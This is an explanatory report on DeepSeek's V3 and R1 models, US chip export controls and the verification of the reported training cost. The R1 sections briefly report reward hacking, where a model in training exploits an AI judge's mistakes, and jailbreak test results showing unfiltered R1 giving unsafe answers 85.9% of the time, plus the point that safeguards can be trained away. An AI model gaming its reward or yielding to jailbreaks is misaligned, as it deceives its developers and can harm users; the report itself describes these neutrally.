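# DeepSeek's 2025 models and the American lead in AI: costs, reactions and export controls

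## American chip controls and the AI lead before DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company and a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. R1 came close to the best American models. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, and estimated that V3's final training run cost under $6 million. Many people took this as proof of rapid diffusion, the spread of an AI capability, or of the means to build it, from its first developers to others. They concluded that the United States could not hold a lead by keeping advanced chips from China, as its export controls had tried to do for a little over two years. Others concluded that the controls should be tighter.

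### Why chips

An AI model needs computing power, or compute, at two stages. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In deployment, also called inference, the model answers users' requests, often in many copies at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that both stages, at large scale, often take thousands of specialized chips, known as GPUs, in a data center. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs. Training divides one job among many chips that must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them (the interconnect) matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference depends more on memory, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights as it produces an answer.

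Sastry and colleagues argue for compute as a point of control mainly because governments can withhold chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical goods that a seller can refuse to ship, and a handful of companies dominate the crucial steps in their supply chain. Frontier computing power has also remained concentrated in the United States and China, whose combined share *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts at about 90%.

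Compute is only one source of AI progress, however. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing resources behind AI were growing about 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms contributed a further threefold. If the second estimate is right, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of a stock three times as large after one year. Chip controls have almost no effect on that kind of improvement. They could slow a capable rival, and perhaps keep it behind, but nobody could expect them to stop its progress.

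### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. The official reasons were largely military. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS pointed to China's rapid progress in supercomputing and wanted to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips with military applications. AI was mentioned as one of the things supercomputers make possible. The Biden administration's later use of the controls shows more clearly the broader aim of a lasting lead in AI.

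The first version of the controls covered only chips that exceeded BIS's thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, CSIS explains, so a chip could avoid them by staying under either one. Officials knew that the rule would stop Nvidia's A100 and its upcoming H100. They expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for the Chinese market. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can disable parts of them after manufacture by blowing tiny electrical fuses, usually to make defective chips usable. It used the fuses to slow the A100's interconnect without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering.

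Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It changed the thresholds in October 2023, blocking the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. In the intervening year Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China, though that total includes products with little use in AI. Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rule. The H20, introduced in late 2023, has far less processing power than the H100 but strong memory. This makes it poor for training large models but good for running them, according to *Back to the Future*, a chip policy analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China. The H200, a later relative of the H100, adds memory without reducing processing power.

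| Chip | What distinguishes it | Legal status for China in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full processing power and full interconnect speed | Barred; never legal to sell there |
| H800 | An H100 with a slower interconnect, made for China | Barred since October 2023; legal before that |
| H20 | Much less processing power, strong memory; suited to inference | Legal |
| H200 | The H100's processing power with larger and faster memory | Barred |

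### The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its last major chip control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, one week before R1's release and the change of president. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or run mass surveillance, and that the United States had to keep its technological leadership. BIS also wanted the benefits of AI to reach other countries, on conditions it would set.

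Those conditions depended on where a buyer was based. The least restricted group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could obtain chips with few obstacles. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries in the regulations' Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Applications to supply them faced a presumption of denial, meaning that a licence would be refused unless there was an exceptional reason to grant it. The same policy applied to their companies abroad, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by building a data center in Malaysia.

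The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell in between and faced a cap. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the regulation, sets the cap in total processing performance, a score for each chip that exporters add up across a shipment. Each country could receive 790 million units from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Governments that gave Washington security assurances could receive up to twice as much.

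Companies that passed a security review had their own allowances, separate from the national cap. An approved company from a middle-group country had an allowance in each country that rose from 633 million units (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to about 5 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. Approved companies from the top group could instead place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. These rules let American cloud companies expand abroad while making it hard for any country outside the top group to become a rival center of AI.

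The Framework also extended controls beyond hardware for the first time, to the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, and applications on behalf of companies from outside the top group would face a presumption of denial. Open weights, which a developer publishes so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, remained uncontrolled, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. A closed model was also exempt if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best open model. Each stronger open release, wherever it came from, would therefore free more closed models from the licence requirement.

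Exporters did not have to comply with the AI diffusion rule until May 15, 2025, and before enforcement began the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Freezing, sliding and foreign availability

Rhodium Group calls the strategy behind these measures "freeze-in-place". The United States holds China at a fixed level of chip performance while its own companies keep advancing, so the gap widens with each new generation of chips. The alternative is a sliding scale, under which Washington lets Nvidia sell China better chips as Chinese chipmakers improve. The United States stays ahead, but never so far ahead that Chinese customers have to turn to a domestic supplier such as Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, American policy was closer to a sliding scale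 before October 2022.

Advocates of a sliding scale rely on an old argument in trade policy called foreign availability, which holds that there is little point in banning sales of a product that the target country can get elsewhere, since the ban only shuts American sellers out of the market. Defenders of the freeze answer that quantity matters as well as quality. If Huawei can make chips as good as the H20 but not enough of them, each H20 that Nvidia sells still adds to what China can do.

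American law gives the argument some weight. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states as policy that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective" and that the government should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. The same policy statement calls for the United States to maintain its technological leadership, which either side can quote. Another section requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a process for judging whether a foreign product is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective.

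The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests for whether an item is available abroad. The target country must be able to obtain it, the source must not be American, the quality must be comparable, and the quantity must be enough to defeat the control. For a country such as China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs, a much lower bar than the demand of its whole economy. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item meets all four, the government must lift the national security control or grant the licence, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, allow an extension of up to twelve more months while American diplomats try to persuade the foreign supplier's government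 to cut off the supply. If the diplomats fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement.

On paper, that procedure is a strong way to get controls lifted once a technology has spread. But it applies only to items that the government controls "for national security purposes," and the licence requirements for chips and model weights in the AGORA text come under a different legal heading, "regional stability." On a plain reading, a chipmaker could not use the procedure to force the government to lift those requirements. The chipmaker could still cite foreign availability, but officials would be free to accept or reject the argument.

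DeepSeek's models would in any case have been awkward evidence that a chip meets the legal test, which is whether China can get an equivalent chip from a source other than the United States. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia hardware. A strong Chinese model built on American chips shows that capability has spread, and may show that a developer needs fewer chips than people had supposed, but it does not show that China has a second source of chips. Evidence of a second source would have to come from Huawei.

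### No expiry dates

None of the controls of 2022, 2023 or January 2025 had an expiry date. *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls* (Shane and Scheetz, 2018) says the 2018 Act gave export controls "permanent statutory authority," so Congress does not have to renew them. The country caps in the AI Diffusion Framework ran only to 2027, and *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes them as a "three-year roadmap." But BIS meant to set new caps after an annual review, and the underlying licence requirement had no end date. By contrast, Congress set a seven-year limit on the authority in a 2024 law on exports to Iran, which the U.S. Code prints alongside the 2018 Act.

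The government could revise all of these controls at its own discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued both *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and the 2025 Framework as interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect while still inviting comments. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. Policy could move quickly in either direction, but the controls stayed in place unless someone acted. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, because the best chips keep improving while the permitted ones do not.

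### Two predictions

R1 appeared a week after the Framework and set up something close to a test of two predictions about how a government responds when its technology spreads to rivals. The first is that it relaxes its controls, because once a rival can build nearly the same thing, they cost American companies sales without adding security. The second is that the government becomes alarmed and protects what remains of its lead, closing the gaps through which capability escaped and extending controls to things it had previously left alone. Rhodium Group saw the same choice in American policy after DeepSeek, between a sliding scale and a harder freeze.

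Governments change export controls for many reasons, so the direction of a change is not enough to show which prediction is right. If Washington permits a chip in exchange for a concession in a trade dispute, that is weak evidence for the first prediction. The evidence is much stronger if Washington cites the strength of Huawei's chips and Huawei can in fact supply them in quantity. A new restriction supports the second prediction only if the rival's progress prompted it. Both predictions can also be partly right, because a government can loosen controls on one thing, such as chips, while tightening them on another, such as model weights.

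People measure the American lead in AI in at least four ways. Capability is usually expressed as the number of months a Chinese model takes to reach the level of an American one. Training cost compares what each side spends to reach that level. Computing power depends on how many chips each side has and how fast they are. Share of use measures whose models people and businesses adopt. The lead can shrink on one measure but not on another. A Chinese developer might match an American model within months and at low cost even though China has far fewer chips, and a free model with open weights can win users from a better model that users must pay for. Chip controls directly affect only computing power, and any effect on the other three measures comes through it.

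## What DeepSeek released and how it trained on restricted chips

DeepSeek grew out of its parent, High-Flyer, a fund that Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded in 2016. High-Flyer applied machine learning to trading and built large computing clusters to do it. Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, three months before Washington barred exports of the H800 chip to China. He runs the company as chief executive, and High-Flyer funds it.

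DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company did the main part of the training in under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares this with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, since those clusters do much more than train one model. Still, 2,048 chips was a small number for a model of this quality, and DeepSeek managed with it by saving computation, memory and waiting time in several places.

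### How V3 saved computing power and memory

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. The feed-forward parts hold most of the model's weights, or parameters.

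An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. V3 divides the feed-forward part of nearly every layer into 257 smaller networks called experts, a design known as mixture of experts. One expert processes every token. A component called the router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and weights their outputs by those scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer parameters, takes 2,448 billion. All of V3's parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

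Routers tend to favor a few experts, so the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias that the software adjusts after every training step, lowering it slightly if the expert received too many tokens and raising it if the expert received too few. The bias affects which experts get a token, but not how much their outputs count. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, switching to this method raised the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 40.2 to 46.3, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

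DeepSeek applied its new balancing method to an existing technique, mixture of experts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) traces the technique from a 2020 Google translation system through the French company Mistral's Mixtral model to a paper DeepSeek published in January 2024. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, already used it. V2 cost over 40% less to train than the company's earlier dense model, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

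Attention also takes memory and time, mostly when the model is answering users. To produce each new token, the model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, and it stores them to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation this store grows large, and the chip spends more time reading it than doing arithmetic. V3 has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel, each with a 128-number key and a 128-number value. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry information about the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from them. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, in which groups of heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 can handle,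 V3 needs roughly 9 gigabytes and Llama 66. DeepSeek introduced this technique, which it calls multi-head latent attention, with V2.

V3 also does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory for each number and in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits cover only a narrow range of values. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers until the largest one fits, so a single extreme value can push all the ordinary ones toward zero. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled small groups separately (128 intermediate results at a time, or a 128-by-128 block of weights), so an extreme value affects only its own group. They also found that the H800 kept too few digits when it added up long series of 8-bit products, with an error of nearly 2% in one test. To fix this, they moved the running total to more precise storage after every 128 terms.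 They kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

In trial runs of 8-bit training on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Other researchers had trained models at low precision, and DeepSeek's contribution was to make 8-bit training work on a very large one.

Multi-token prediction gets more learning out of the same text. A language model normally trains by predicting the next token. DeepSeek trained V3 to also predict the token after that, using a small extra module and adapting a method that Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024. In DeepSeek's test on a 229-billion-parameter model, the extra task raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, with small gains on most other benchmarks and a small loss on MMLU. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to speed up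 output by drafting tokens for the main model to check.

### Working around slow links

Mixture of experts reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back at almost every layer. Data moved between chips at 160 gigabytes per second within a server and 50 between servers. Nvidia had slowed the links within servers to comply with the export rules. The links between servers used InfiniBand, a separate network also found in H100 clusters, so the export rules were only partly responsible for the slow communication. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that, without optimization, the chips would spend about as much time communicating as computing.

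DeepSeek first reduced traffic on the slowest links, which connected the servers. The router could send each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server, and faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips.

They then hid most of the remaining delay with DualPipe, a scheduling method they developed. Training alternates between a forward pass, which produces predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. DualPipe pairs part of one batch's forward pass with part of another batch's backward pass, so a chip can compute for one while it exchanges data for the other. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the stack of layers, which reduces the time chips sit idle. DualPipe splits the backward pass into smaller pieces, an idea from an earlier method called ZeroBubble.

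These workarounds took up memory and processing capacity. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory. DeepSeek also assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, to moving data, which made them unavailable for the model's own arithmetic. In its technical report, DeepSeek asks chipmakers for hardware that would take over this job.

Slow links also limit how fast the finished model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second per user for a system with one expert on each chip and ordinary InfiniBand links. On Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips by much faster links, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. DeepSeek's engineering made the H800 good enough to train V3, but a company with better chips could still run the same model much faster.

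### R1-Zero and automatically checked answers

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to train a reasoning model and describes two, R1-Zero and R1. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025.

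R1-Zero was the more radical experiment because DeepSeek trained it without the human-written worked solutions that developers usually use to teach a model to reason. Instead, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. Developers had already used this method to make chatbots helpful and polite, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, but those rewards depend on subjective judgments. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. R1-Zero received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

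DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model as the judge because a model in training often learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. This limited the method to questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek left out even mathematical proofs, which it could not reliably mark automatically.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. For each question the model writes a group of G answers (16 for R1-Zero), which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

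$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If the model gives four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards, leaving aside the format reward, are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has about −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question, where it is rare, than on an easy one. When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

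Training then adjusts the model to maximize this objective, averaged over questions:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives answer i, divided by the probability before the update. Maximizing the objective makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits how far a single update can go. With ε at 0.2, making the correct answer in the example more likely stops raising the objective once that answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. DeepSeek set ε at 10, a very loose limit, in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 because a tight limit discarded the learning signal from too many tokens. The last term,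 multiplied by a small number β, penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO mainly saves resources. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek's researchers developed GRPO before R1 and also used it to train V2 and V3. When they compared the two algorithms on a small model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics problems, so the choice of algorithm probably explains little of R1's ability.

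R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Mercer and colleagues, who wrote two weeks after the release, give 71.0%. The model's answers also grew longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek's researchers called one such self-correction an "aha moment".

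It is less clear how much of this ability was new. V3-Base had already seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers deliberately. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for reasoning and that reinforcement learning brings it out. In their early trials on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the method produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and they recommend starting from a large, capable model.

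### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it was poor at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which human annotators and V3 then rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but made the reasoning easier to read.
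3. It used the resulting model to generate solutions to many problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Because AI models supplied those last rewards, DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

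The extra stages mostly turned a capable but awkward model into a usable product. AIME accuracy fell to 59.0% after the first stage, recovered to 74.0% and then 78.1%, and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model compares the quality of general answers, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. R1 was also much better than R1-Zero at competitive programming, but it scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

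DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models, which it built on open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. V3 had also learned from the outputs of an early R1 model. The version based on Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 training steps. Once a strong reasoning model exists, copying its skill into a small model is much cheaper than developing the skill there from scratch. Guo and colleagues add that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need computing power.

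### Scores and prices in January 2025

Later models have since beaten all of these scores, but in January 2025 the scores put R1 close to the best models available. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, and ran the other tests itself.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
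| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics, mostly easier | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (percentile) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 20.3 |
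| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but trailed it in science and factual recall. In software repair, the best scores from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were within two points of one another. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

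Test questions can leak into training data, so exams held after a model is trained are a useful check. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

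The prices were further apart than the scores. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives these for a million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview. Its price advantage over models without a reasoning stage was smaller than the table suggests, because R1 wrote far more per problem. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens of output. At these prices, R1's reasoning cost about 1.9 cents per problem and GPT-4o's output 0.7 cents, though R1 solved 61.8% of the problems and GPT-4o 24.7%. Because o1 also reasons at length, most of R1's per-token price advantage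 over it probably carried over to the price per problem. Companies set prices for business reasons, however, so a low price does not prove that R1 was equally cheap to run or train.

### What others did with the published models

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them with almost no conditions. V3's weights had come with limits on military and some other uses, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. DeepSeek described its methods for both models in unusual detail but kept the training data private. Outsiders could therefore run and modify the models and try the methods, but could not repeat the training exactly.

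DeepSeek could not control the price of R1 because its weights were open, and any company with suitable chips could offer it. Taboga observes that the cost of renting those chips therefore limited what anyone could charge. V3 could also run outside a data center. Zhao and colleagues report that third-party software called KTransformers could run the full model on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, at almost 20 tokens per second for a single user.

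DeepSeek released R1's weights without the safety filter it uses on its own service, where V3 separately reviews suspicious conversations. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. Anyone who downloaded R1 could also remove its remaining safeguards through further training.

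Other developers soon built on the release. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new variants, called Chimera, built from models that share V3's architecture. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts of the pipeline and publish everything, including the data. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that, by September 2025, researchers were using R1's methods to improve existing models and extending those methods beyond mathematics and code.

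The quickest documented reproduction came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, five days after R1's release. Mercer and colleagues recount that the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model already specialized in mathematics, with only 8,000 practice problems and no worked solutions. The team used PPO instead of GRPO. The model's AIME score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its score on the broader MATH benchmark rose from 52.4% to 77.2%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include self-correction, as R1-Zero's had.

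The experiment confirmed that the central method worked outside DeepSeek, on a different model and with a different algorithm. DeepSeek reports a similar result with a model of the same size. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, an earlier Qwen model for mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. But the Hong Kong model's 33.3% was far below R1's 79.8%. The Hong Kong team had reproduced the training method in days, without the much larger base model that DeepSeek had trained for two months on 2,048 H800s.

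## What the $5.6 million training cost did and did not measure

The $5.6 million figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours used to train V3 (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
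| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, made up 96% of the total. It took 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days for all 14.8 trillion. The rest went to context extension, which trained the model to handle longer texts, and post-training, which turned it into a usable assistant.

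The rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek used its own cluster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, priced the training of other Chinese models at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At those prices, V3's training would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Directly after giving the $5.6 million figure, DeepSeek wrote that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part matters.) The table also has no line for salaries, data collection or running the finished model, and it doesn't cover the early R1 model whose outputs V3 learned from.

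### Checking the hours

Nobody outside DeepSeek watched the run, but anyone can work out whether the reported hours are plausible. During training, each parameter that the model uses for a token takes part in about six arithmetic operations: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so pre-training took roughly

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

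The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training equal about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing gives the average speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{9.6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}$$

V3's chips averaged about 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which Denain and Wu give as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. V3 mostly used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher. Epoch AI calculated a share of 23%, assuming a version of the H800 that reaches about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster SXM version, which should reach about twice the 16-bit speed, so the share would be 17%.

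These results are ordinary. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15% to 35% of peak speed when they pre-train on H800s. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and that the puzzle was why the run had not cost less. The likely reason is communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that without DeepSeek's workarounds, just sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass could have taken 11 days.

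*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with a general formula for training costs. The formula gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number of hours DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it uses a lower price for computing than DeepSeek did.

At full peak speed, training V3 would have taken about 460,000 hours of chip time. DeepSeek reported nearly six times that, so it could have trained the model in the time it reported. This arithmetic doesn't confirm the reported time, because a less efficient run that took twice as long would also have been possible.

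### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can confirm V3's size from its published weights. Epoch AI calculated from the published configuration file that the experts chosen by the router hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but pointed out that outsiders cannot verify how many tokens of text V3 was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, at the same efficiency, nobody could tell from the weights. Training would then have cost about $11 million, which would still have been cheap.

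DeepSeek also had a motive to be less than frank about its hardware. Allen (2025), who wrote the CSIS report on the company, noted in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House committee, that admitting to using H100s would mean confessing to a breach of American law. Some Chinese news reports said that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them. Allen found DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s for V3 credible, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of the company's techniques make sense only for chips with slow links. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that, before the restrictions took effect, it had delivered the H800s DeepSeek reported using for R1. The type of chip matters a great deal for judging the export controls but much less for judging the cost, since the H800 and H100 have the same processing power.

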